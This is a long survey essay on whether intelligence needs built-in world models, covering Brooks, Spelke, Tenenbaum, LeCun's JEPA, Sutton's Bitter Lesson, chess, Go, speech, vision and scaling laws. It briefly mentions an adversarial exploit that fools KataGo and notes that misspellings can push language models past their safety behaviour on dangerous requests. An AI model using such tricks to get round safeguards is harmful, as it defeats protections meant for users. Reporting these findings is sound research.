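The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) that an internal model of the world hinders a robot. Most robots of the time used their sensors to build a description of the room, planned a route through it, and then moved. Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer of one robot turned it away from anything close, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no layer held a map of the room. Brooks reasoned that a robot that can look again at any moment can use the world as its own model.

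He also argued from evolution that perception and movement must be the hard part of intelligence, and that engineers should begin with them. Life took billions of years to produce animals that see and move well, and comparatively little time to get from there to language and logic.

Brooks's robots showed that a machine can get around a cluttered office without a map. The evidence is unusually clear because anyone could read the code and confirm that there was no map. But the method fails when the relevant object isn't there to look at. Bar-Hillel's reader, for example, can't inspect the toy box. Language models also learned in almost the reverse of the order Brooks recommended, and could write essays while household robots still had trouble with laundry. A machine can evidently learn a good deal of language without first learning to move.

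### Core knowledge and the 2016 list

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke held that infants have an early understanding of a few basic domains, including objects, agents, number and space, which she called core knowledge. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) summarise the findings in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. By two months, infants expect objects to go on existing, move along smooth paths, hold together and not pass through one another. At about three months, they begin to distinguish characters who hinder others from neutral ones. Psychologists often infer such expectations from how long infants look at events that violate them. A two-month-old has already had hundreds of waking hours, so early knowledge isn't necessarily inborn.

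Lake and colleagues used this research, along with work on adults, to list what they thought machines would need in order to learn and think as people do.

| Ingredient | Their reason for it |
|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | Objects behave the same way in a new task, so a learner who understands them needs fewer examples. It can also work out what happens if the blocks in a tower are made of ice or lead. |
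| Intuitive psychology | Someone who sees an expert player avoid a bird in a video game can infer that the bird is dangerous, without having to lose a life to it. |
| Compositionality | A person who knows wheels, motors and handlebars can understand a new kind of vehicle after seeing one. |
| Causal models | Causes show which features belong together. Wood and money both burn, but "flammable" is more central to wood because of what people use it for. |
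| Learning-to-learn | One example can't show how much a category varies, so the learner has to know this from earlier categories. |
| Fast inference | Detailed models are slow to compute with, yet people understand a new scene in a fraction of a second. Learned shortcuts could supply the speed. |

Their best evidence came from handwriting. They had written a program that represented each character as a procedure for drawing it, with strokes made of smaller movements. After training on about 150 characters from five alphabets, the program could recognise a new character from one example about as well as people, who made errors 4% of the time. The best neural networks made errors 23% of the time after the same training. But Lake and colleagues acknowledged that they had built in some of the structure behind the program's success, whereas people might learn it.

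One reviewer objected that such comparisons are unfair, because people bring years of experience to a new task and the networks started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said their point was that machines, too, should start new tasks with rich prior knowledge. Their reply matters more now because language models also start new tasks with a great deal of earlier training, although they get it in a very different way from a child.

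Lake and colleagues took no position on where the ingredients on their list come from, though the list is often read as things engineers must build in. They limited their argument to machines meant to resemble people, and called other approaches to AI perfectly reasonable. But they doubted that a network trained only to predict would form full concepts of agents and goals. Later sections discuss that doubt, tests of intuitive physics, and Frostbite, the video game they used as a challenge.

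### Tenenbaum's architecture

Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, has since taken a position on the question of origins. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, contrasts "scaling up" with "growing up". Scaling up starts with a simple mechanism for learning patterns and relies on world models and reasoning emerging from it. Growing up starts with a mind designed to model the world and choose actions, and adds language later. His evidence includes mice, which learn to handle objects and find their way around without language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. He also cites the uneven abilities of language models: in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on a hard American high-school mathematics contest but got less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders.

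Tenenbaum's alternative, developed with Lio Wong, Tyler Brooke-Wilson and other colleagues, combines a language model with probabilistic programs, which describe uncertain situations. A probabilistic program might specify that an athlete is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that stronger teams usually win. An inference algorithm then calculates how an observed result should change those probabilities. The latest version, the "model synthesis architecture", writes a small program for each new problem. One of the team's tests used canoe races.

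1. The system receives a description: "In the first race, Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay." It then has to judge how hard Sam tried.
2. A language model translates the sentence into a formal condition, a statement that the team of Val and Gale lost race 1 to the team of Sam and Kay. It translates the question into a query about Sam's effort in that race. At this stage, "lost" and "effort" are only labels.
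3. The language model proposes relevant background in ordinary English, for instance that strength varies between athletes and that stronger ones are more likely to put in extra effort.
4. It turns these proposals into a probabilistic program, which defines strength, effort and winning in terms of one another. The labels now have a precise meaning.
5. An inference algorithm runs the program and works out which levels of effort are likely, given the result.

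A much simpler program than theirs shows what the last step adds. Suppose every athlete is equally likely to be weak (1) or strong (2), the team with the higher total wins, and a coin flip decides ties. Four athletes can have 16 combinations of strengths. Sam and Kay's team has the higher total in 5 of them and ties in 6, which makes 8 wins if each tie counts as half a win. Sam is strong in 5.5 of those 8, so learning that the team won raises the chance that Sam is strong from 50% to about 69%, and the same is true for Kay.

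In the second race, Val and Harper beat Sam and Ness. Running the program on both results returns Sam to exactly 50% but raises Kay to about 76%, even though Kay wasn't in the second race. Sam won with Kay and lost with Ness, so Kay probably deserves some of the credit for the first win. The program doesn't need a separate rule about absent teammates, because this conclusion follows from the definitions.

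The prototype can also add causes that nobody anticipated. Tenenbaum's team asked people to invent complications, such as "Kay didn't get enough sleep last night", and gave these to the system. It generated a description of how each complication might affect performance and added it to the program. Its judgements were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone. That supports the architecture as an account of how people think, but matching people's judgements doesn't show that the system is right about canoe races.

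Tenenbaum acknowledges that the approach is "not nearly as far along" as industrial scaling and that its prototypes work only on small scales. In every domain where his field has models that predict human judgements very well, scientists wrote at least part of the code by hand. Since no one writes code for a child's mind, he has to explain where its programs come from.

The model synthesis architecture is Tenenbaum's attempt at an answer, but it gets its background knowledge about strength, effort and lost sleep from a language model trained on large amounts of text and code. Large-scale training therefore supplies the sense of relevance that Dreyfus thought nobody could write down, while the designers supply the programming language and the inference methods. The prototype is a hybrid, and its success can't show that the parts the designers supplied had to be built in. A language model that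 learned to write and run such programs would get the same mechanism through training.

### LeCun's prediction in an abstract space

Yann LeCun agrees with Tenenbaum that intelligence requires a world model, but he expects a machine to learn that model from observation. As a student, he had disagreed with Chomsky and concluded that "we learn everything". He disagrees with the builders of language models about what a network should learn to predict.

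He starts from video. In a film of a car on a tree-lined road, one can predict roughly where the car will be in a second, but not the position of every leaf. A network that has to give a single prediction for every pixel does best by averaging the possibilities, which produces a blur. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder converts the present scene into a list of numbers, *s*, and the later scene into another list, *s*′. A predictor takes *s*, together with any action *a*, and computes a prediction *P*(*s*, *a*). Training then reduces the distance between the prediction and *s*′:

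*L* = ‖*P*(*s*, *a*) − *s*′‖²

Since the network never has to reproduce the leaves, the encoder can leave them out and keep the car. But it could also leave out everything and give the same numbers for every scene. Prediction would then be perfect but useless, so designers add a term to the training objective that keeps the representations varied. After training, a robot can use the predictor to estimate the results of possible actions before moving, and choose the action whose predicted result is closest to its goal. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, a version built at Meta, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

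The argument about leaves doesn't carry over to text. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it doesn't need to average them. LeCun has also argued in talks that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance *e* of making the answer irreparably wrong, the chance that *n* tokens are all fine is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For *e* = 0.1% and *n* = 5,000, that is less than 1%. But the calculation assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and correct it. Current models complete many long tasks without supervision, as Transformer also reports, which would be very unlikely if they could never correct an early mistake.

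LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to develop world models. The theory behind these models still has gaps. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that one form of JEPA recovers the hidden variables of a world, up to a simple linear change, if and only if those variables follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Many variables don't, such as whether a light is on. Even in the Gaussian case, one number in the representation may mix two variables, such as an object's position and speed. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) sets out further assumptions under which information about actions lets the network separate them.

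In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which measured how closely text models match vision models in which items they represent as similar. A JEPA text model with 109 million parameters matched the vision models more closely than any language model they tried, including one with 72 billion. This is good evidence that the training objective can matter more than size for this kind of match. The comparison didn't test whether the small model could plan or solve problems.

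Other builders of world models disagree that a network should skip the pixels. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts a change in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video so that people can check the prediction against what happens.

#### The four-year-old and the text

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he said at a conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He has supported this with a calculation that exists in at least two versions. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records the earlier one, and the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports the later one.

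| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes | 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes |
| Child's waking time by age four | 16,000 hours = 57.6 million seconds | the same |
| Visual input per second | 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes = 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| Child's total | about 1,150 terabytes | about 115 terabytes |
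| Child's total ÷ text | about 58 (LeCun said 50) | about 2 |

The child's advantage in data falls from more than fiftyfold to twofold, mostly because the assumed rate for the optic nerves is ten times lower. Some estimates put that rate at 1 to 10 megabits per second, which would give the child between 7 and 72 terabytes, and at the low end that is less than the language model has received.

Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of how much there was to learn. Bytes measure the size of a recording, while information, in the technical sense, depends on how hard each new piece was to predict from what came before. At LeCun's later rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, almost all of it predictable from the first second. LeCun replies that a network needs this redundancy to learn by prediction. He has a point, since pure noise is completely unpredictable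 and contains nothing to learn. But then the amount of useful structure in the data is what matters, and neither raw bytes nor technical information measures that.

The choice of unit can also reverse the result. Counted in words, the model receives far more data than a child, as the estimates from Griffiths and colleagues showed. Even the deliberately high figure for a child in *AI Learning Efficiency*, about 105 million words by age four, is a tiny fraction of the roughly 15 trillion words in LeCun's 20 trillion tokens.

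A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a fair comparison would include the images that current models train on, and people who are blind or deafblind. People born blind receive almost none of the terabytes of visual data that LeCun describes, yet they learn how objects behave and grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so the amount of visual data can't be what makes the difference. They still have touch and movement, however, so their case doesn't settle whether a mind needs contact with the physical world.

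## The view that general methods and more computation are enough

Tenenbaum and LeCun both want engineers to design a machine around a model of the world, though LeCun expects the machine to learn the model's contents. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about what minds contain. He said engineers should not build in ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, three of which are also on Spelke's list of core knowledge. He argued that the world is endlessly complex, so a machine should contain only general methods for discovering that complexity.

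Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew the argument from seventy years of AI research.

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Sutton gave no rate, but if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty.
2. Researchers work as if the supply were fixed, because a project usually ends before the change matters much. With a fixed supply, adding human knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to improve a program.
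3. Built-in knowledge therefore helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying.
4. Later it becomes a limit. Progress levels off, and the added knowledge complicates the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.
5. Search and learning go on improving as computation grows, and the breakthrough eventually comes from them.

Sutton's claim is about research strategy. He wants an intelligent machine to find its own representations of objects and agents, and he doesn't claim that enlarging today's networks will be enough. A February 2026 post on Econlib argued that scaling still needs human ingenuity, since nobody got GPT-4 from earlier architectures just by adding data. A commenter correctly replied that looking for better general learning methods doesn't refute Sutton. But Sutton doesn't say when general methods will "eventually" win, so he can always answer that a hand-built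 system's lead today is temporary.

### Chess

Strong chess players consider very few positions. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master, thinking aloud, looked at 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon described two ways to program a computer to play chess. A type A program examines every legal move to a fixed depth. A type B program picks out the moves worth exploring and follows them until no exchange of pieces is in progress.

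Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves in each position, three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, and evaluating them at a microsecond each would take over 16 minutes. He thought a program that recognised standard situations, as masters do, would be much more efficient. But he warned against designing the strategy "in our own image", since computers are good at calculation and poor at recognition.

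Both types score the positions they reach and work backward. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave positions worth +1, −7 and −6 to White. White should choose the move that leads to +1. Once a program has found that one move guarantees +1, it can abandon another as soon as it finds a single reply that leaves White with less. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never makes the program miss a better move within the depth it searches. With 30 possible moves in each position, looking six half-moves ahead gives 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions, but if the program happens to try the best moves first, it needs to score only 2 × 30³ − 1 = 53,999 of them.

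With the best possible pruning, searching one half-move deeper multiplies the work by about √30, or 5.5. If the price of computation halves every two years, a fixed budget therefore buys one more half-move about every five years, without any new idea about chess. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, played versions of it that searched to different depths against one another. An extra half-move added about 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths.

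Chess programmers first tried to select moves as people do, by considering only the plausible ones. David Slate and Larry Atkin's program at Northwestern University won the first three North American computer championships this way. But they had grown deeply dissatisfied with the part that chose plausible moves, according to their account quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*. In 1973 they rewrote the program to search every move, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm", and within months it won that year's title. At the 1980 world championship, Belle tied with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and then beat it convincingly in a playoff. *Computer Chess and Search* calls the result perhaps the best evidence up to that time for the value of deeper search.

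In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. His team eventually built Deep Blue, which had 480 custom chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, examining Shannon's billion positions takes about five seconds. In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. A later section covers Herbert Simon's and Douglas Hofstadter's predictions about chess.

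Sutton describes Deep Blue's result as a victory for massive, deep search over human knowledge of chess, but the machine contained a great deal of that knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it used about 8,000 features to evaluate a position. Grandmasters helped prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the machine could also consult statistics from 700,000 games. Its search was not wholly uniform either, because it followed some forcing lines further than others. It lacked the master's ability to see at a glance which few moves deserve attention. Deep Blue is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that championship chess requires this ability, but it does not show that human knowledge of chess is unnecessary.

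### Go

In Go, a player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, and counting stones is a poor guide to who is winning. Early programs relied on hand-coded patterns and rules because strong play seemed to need a trained sense of which arrangements of stones are good.

To build Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games played online by strong amateurs and professionals, until it correctly predicted the next move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself, and a separate network learned to estimate who would win. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

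AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), had no human games. It learned by repeating this cycle:

1. A network takes in a position and gives a probability *p* for each move, along with an estimate *v* of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. A search runs 1,600 simulations from the position, mostly along moves that the network rates highly. It produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
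3. The program chooses a move using π and plays on against itself until the game ends with a result *z*, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training lowers (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*, plus a small penalty for large weights. The network thus gets better at predicting both the winner and the outcome of the search, and the next search starts from better advice.

After three days of training on 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse. This comparison is the clearest evidence for Sutton's claim that human knowledge can hold a system back, because the two networks differed only in the source of their training games.

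AlphaGo Zero's designers still supplied the rules, the search method and a network suited to a grid. They also built in the assumption that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference, which is the sort of symmetry Sutton would leave out. Its successor, AlphaZero, did not use this symmetry and won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero also learned chess from the rules alone. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, it won 155 and lost 6, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. So Shannon was partly right about type B, because a program that chooses well which moves to examine can manage with a thousandth of the search. Unlike Deep Blue, which played without the master's selectivity, AlphaZero acquired something like it in training, although its engineers hadn't built it in.

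What programs learn from self-play is probably not the same thing that masters have. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. A human amateur learned the strategy and used it successfully. Strong human players aren't fooled by it, so KataGo doesn't judge the safety of a group of stones the way they do.

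### Speech

From 1971 to 1976, the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, paid several teams to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Many researchers expected that a machine would need a listener's knowledge of speech sounds, grammar and the topic. Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, divided such knowledge among separate modules, which posted their hypotheses on a shared "blackboard".

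Sutton says that statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat those based on human knowledge, but the winning system drew on both. That system was Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, which understood about 95% of its test sentences, according to Dennis Klatt's 1977 review. Hearsay-II understood about 90% at best and two other systems less than half, though their tasks were not equally hard. Harpy's designers combined every permitted sentence into a network of about 15,000 states, which the program searched by keeping only the most promising paths. They took part of the design from Dragon, an early hidden Markov system, but people wrote Harpy's grammar and pronunciation rules, so its success is better evidence for search than for learning.

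Learning took over in the following decade. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a series of unseen states, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities, and training estimates these probabilities from recordings. The recogniser then chooses the words *W* that maximise

*P*(sounds | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

For example, if the sounds fit "ice cream" and "I scream" equally well, but "ice cream" is thirty times as common in the training text, the recogniser selects "ice cream" without needing a rule of grammar.

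Sphinx, built by Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues in the late 1980s, recognized 94% of words correctly on a task with a 997-word vocabulary and a simple grammar, even for speakers who were not in its training data. Lee's team had improved its statistical models, known as hidden Markov models, by adding knowledge of speech, such as the way neighbouring sounds change one another. In 2011, Seide, Li and Yu used a deep neural network to score the sounds, which cut the word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. They kept the hidden Markov model and the pronunciation dictionary. OpenAI's Whisper (2022), trained on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts, uses neither, but its input still divides frequencies on a scale derived from experiments on human hearing.

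Over fifty years, learning replaced hand-built knowledge of speech one piece at a time. At each stage, the best system combined learning with hand-built knowledge of whatever its designers had not yet found a way for it to learn.

### Vision

In Marr's theory, vision begins with finding edges, and for decades engineers also built similar features into their programs. SIFT, a popular set of these features, describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. A separate program then learned which combinations of features indicated a cat or a bus.

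In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network with 60 million weights, trained for about six days on two graphics processors. The network's five guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used features designed by people.

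Krizhevsky and colleagues found detectors for edges and patches of colour in the network's first layer. Training had produced much the same mechanism that engineers used to write by hand. Recognition may well begin with edges, as some theorists believed, but the engineers who thought they had to supply the edge detectors were wrong.

The network still relied on human knowledge, both in its convolutional filters and in the labels that people had given to its 1.2 million training photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained it on mirror images, using their knowledge that reflection doesn't change what an object is. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network needs convolution by cutting images into squares and feeding them to a transformer, which has very few built-in assumptions about how images are laid out. The transformer did somewhat worse than convolutional networks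 of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, but overtook them when trained first on 300 million images. This fits the pattern Sutton describes, in which a built-in assumption helps when data are scarce but loses its advantage when they are plentiful.

Sutton chose these four cases himself, and all of them had an easy way to score success and either plentiful data or a perfect simulator. Rothschild's example of Newton's laws, which general-purpose networks fail to recover from observations, shows that Sutton's lesson doesn't apply everywhere yet. Protein structure is a useful test because Sutton didn't choose it. The breakthrough came in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. It relied on designed-in knowledge, including components built around three-dimensional geometry and evolutionary comparisons between proteins.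 Some of that knowledge later proved unnecessary. In AlphaFold 3 (2024), the designers removed much of the special geometry and simplified the processing of the comparisons, and accuracy improved on many tasks.

### Scaling laws

Sutton did not estimate how much a given amount of computation improves a system, but researchers have since measured how much it reduces the loss, the average error in a network's predictions. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) reviews studies of images, sound and text in which the loss falls as a power law with an exponent between −0.07 and −0.35. With an exponent of −0.1, for instance, ten times as much training multiplies the loss by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79.

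The best-known formula for language models comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). If *N* is the number of weights, or parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens, the loss is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

They estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data. The large model in this comparison is Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test the findings.

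| | Small model | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | 1 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, *D* | 20 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Cost of finite size, *A*/*N*^α | 0.354 | 0.083 |
| Cost of finite data, *B*/*D*^β | 0.536 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 2.58 | 1.94 |
| Predicted loss with the 2024 constants | 2.53 | 1.97 |

Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so Chinchilla needed 4,900 times as much computation as the small model. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right token, so the geometric mean of *p* rises from e^−2.58, or 7.6%, for the small model to e^−1.94, or 14.4%, for Chinchilla.

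The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used roughly as much computation with a quarter of the parameters. It scored 67.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

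Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from a graph in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. Their own estimates were *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The predictions for the two models hardly change, but Chinchilla's predicted loss is now 0.16 above the estimated floor, *E*, instead of 0.25. Further scaling on that kind of text could therefore reduce the loss by less than the old constants implied. Any such floor is an extrapolation and applies only to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens.

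### Why the loss does not tell us what a model can do

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which don't depend on any given ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on adding two numbers correctly, and a model learns to add, which raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 10% to 100%. Its average loss falls by ln 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00023. The difference in loss between the small model and Chinchilla is nearly three thousand times as large. Two models with equal losses could therefore differ in whether they can add, and a curve that predicts the loss to two decimal places might not show the change.

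Researchers who expect lower loss to bring new abilities usually rely on what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. It holds that a model that predicts unseen text well can't have memorised it, so it must have found regularities that summarise the training data. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, argued that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. But a model may lower its loss a long way by learning spelling, set phrases and common facts before further gains require deeper understanding. Some networks do learn more than this. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite one trained on moves in the board game Othello that formed a representation of the board and used it to choose moves. They take this as partial support for the hypothesis, since nobody has shown that lower loss produces such representations in general.

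### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish weak and strong versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that a model's loss on new data falls as a power law as training computation grows. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Researchers can test the weak version by training a larger model and checking whether its loss fits the power law, but most people care about the power law only if it is connected with what models can do.

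Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the strong version of this view doesn't specify which abilities will appear, or when. They call its appeal to unpredictable abilities "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". If a model of some size can't do a task, a proponent can say that a larger one will, so no failure at any finite size refutes the claim that some size is enough.

Some of the apparent surprises may come from how researchers score the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that abilities can seem to appear suddenly because the test gives no credit for partial success. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*¹⁰. As *q* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead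 counted how many digits had to be changed to correct each answer, the sudden jump in arithmetic became a gradual improvement. Getting the whole answer right still matters to anyone who needs a correct sum, but the scoring method makes the sudden jump easier to explain.

The objection is strongest against a hypothesis that includes unpredictability in its definition, and a supporter of scaling can drop that part. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a forecast that came close to the model's actual success rate on a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Such forecasts can fail, so a scaling hypothesis made up of them can be refuted one ability at a time. The claim that scale will be enough for *every* ability is still as hard to refute.

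Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that we know how to measure abilities in machines. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists some grounds for thinking that the tests measure the same thing. We need separate evidence that they do so in a language model. In the economist Joshua Gans's 2026 model, which the Econlib post describes, greater scale raises average quality, but errors remain scattered among tasks that look alike to the user. A lawyer therefore can't tell from a good average whether the system has read a particular clause correctly.

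The most useful current measure of overall progress is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, a rise of about 10 points a year. But the index compares finished products, and between releases companies changed the architecture, the data and the later stages of training, and let models compute for longer before answering. The rise is therefore good evidence that general methods with growing computation kept producing more capable systems, as Sutton expected, but much weaker evidence that size alone caused the improvement.

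## Two views of what the success shows about minds

Sutton's lesson is about building machines, but it cast doubt on many theories about people. Cognitive scientists disagree about how much the machines' success bears on those theories. Some think it has removed the best reasons to believe that human thought is symbolic. Others accept that the machines are capable, or at least look capable, but deny that we can learn much about minds from this.

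### The old evidence for symbols

Rumelhart and McClelland concluded from their 1986 past-tense network that a rule can describe what children do without being part of what goes on in their heads. The network was weak support for this idea because it produced forms like "membled". Griffiths and colleagues made the same case in 2025 with much better networks. Brenden Lake, one of those colleagues, was first author on the 2016 list of ingredients for human-like machines.

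They point out that nobody has seen a symbol in a brain. Theorists inferred symbols from behaviour, because people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences they have never heard, and learn a great deal from a few examples. They argue that if networks now do these things about as well, judged by the same standards, the behaviours are no longer a reason to prefer symbols as the explanation.

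There is fairly good evidence that AI models can combine ideas. An image generator can draw a teddy bear riding a skateboard in Times Square, and a language model can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. But misspellings or odd capital letters can still lead a language model to respond unsafely to dangerous requests, which looks more like reliance on familiar wording than systematic understanding. People aren't perfectly systematic either. In some experiments they take shortcuts that break the rules, and suitably trained networks match the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models do.

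Language models also produce new sentences. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early and small model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Mistakes such as "the dog are barking" would also count as new, but most of the new text was grammatical. A symbol system can in principle handle sentences of any length, whereas many networks do worse on inputs longer than those they trained on. Theorists have long blamed limited memory for people's trouble with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." Griffiths and colleagues think the same explanation may apply to some of the networks' failures.

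Their evidence on fast learning depends on a technique called meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many small learning problems instead of one large one. Each problem has a few labelled examples and some new items to label, and training adjusts the weights according to how well the network labels the new items. If the problems involve categories of pictures that are always defined by shape, the network acquires a bias towards shape, as it would towards colour if colour defined the categories. It can then learn a new category of the same kind from a handful of pictures. Researchers have also used meta-learning to train networks that learn small artificial languages, with exact rules, from few examples. Griffiths and colleagues see in-context learning in language models as a form of meta-learning.

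This is the weakest part of their case. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that language models trained on roughly as many words as a person hears are much less impressive. And when researchers generate the practice problems from a grammar, the network learns its bias only because they chose problems that convey their own knowledge of the grammar.

Griffiths and colleagues propose reconciling the two views using Marr's levels. Symbol systems describe the problem a mind has to solve, and neural networks describe how it approximates the solution. Consider the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." It is invalid, because dogs also need water and are not flowers, but people often accept such arguments when the conclusion is true. World knowledge also interferes with language models' judgements of validity. Logic is needed to define the right answer, but a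 mind that simply applied the rules of logic would not be influenced by whether the conclusion was believable.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that such a network must be implementing a symbol system, and Griffiths and colleagues accept that this is possible. They add that modern networks show these behaviours only after training on language, computer code, mathematics and other products of symbol systems. The networks' success therefore weakens an argument for symbols but doesn't show that human minds lack them. To go further, researchers have to look inside the networks, which a later section covers.

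Rothschild points out that even psychologists who believe people are born with a lot of knowledge, such as Spelke, treat learning as central to development. He says the dispute is about what kind of learning this is, and that modern AI relies mainly on supervised learning, in which a learner corrects its output against a known answer. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) is even more optimistic. It argues that cognitive scientists can now build models that solve the problems people face outside the laboratory, and then work out how the models do it.

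### Chomsky's objection

Chomsky thinks this view is wrong about explanation, because a theory of language has to explain why children learn the languages they do and not others. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, he complained that programs like ChatGPT have no limits on what they can learn, and so can't tell possible languages from impossible ones.

He gives the example of forming questions. If a network would learn the rule "move the first 'is' to the front" as easily as it learns the rule English uses, its success with English doesn't explain why no human language uses the first rule, because it would have learned either rule.

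This is a good objection to a learner with no preferences, but every network has an inductive bias that makes some languages easier for it to learn than others. Experiments can test whether these are the same languages that children find easier, and a later section covers the evidence along with Steven Piantadosi's case that language models refute Chomsky. In any event, Chomsky's objection is about explanation, and a network could speak a human language perfectly without explaining human language.

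### The intractability theorem

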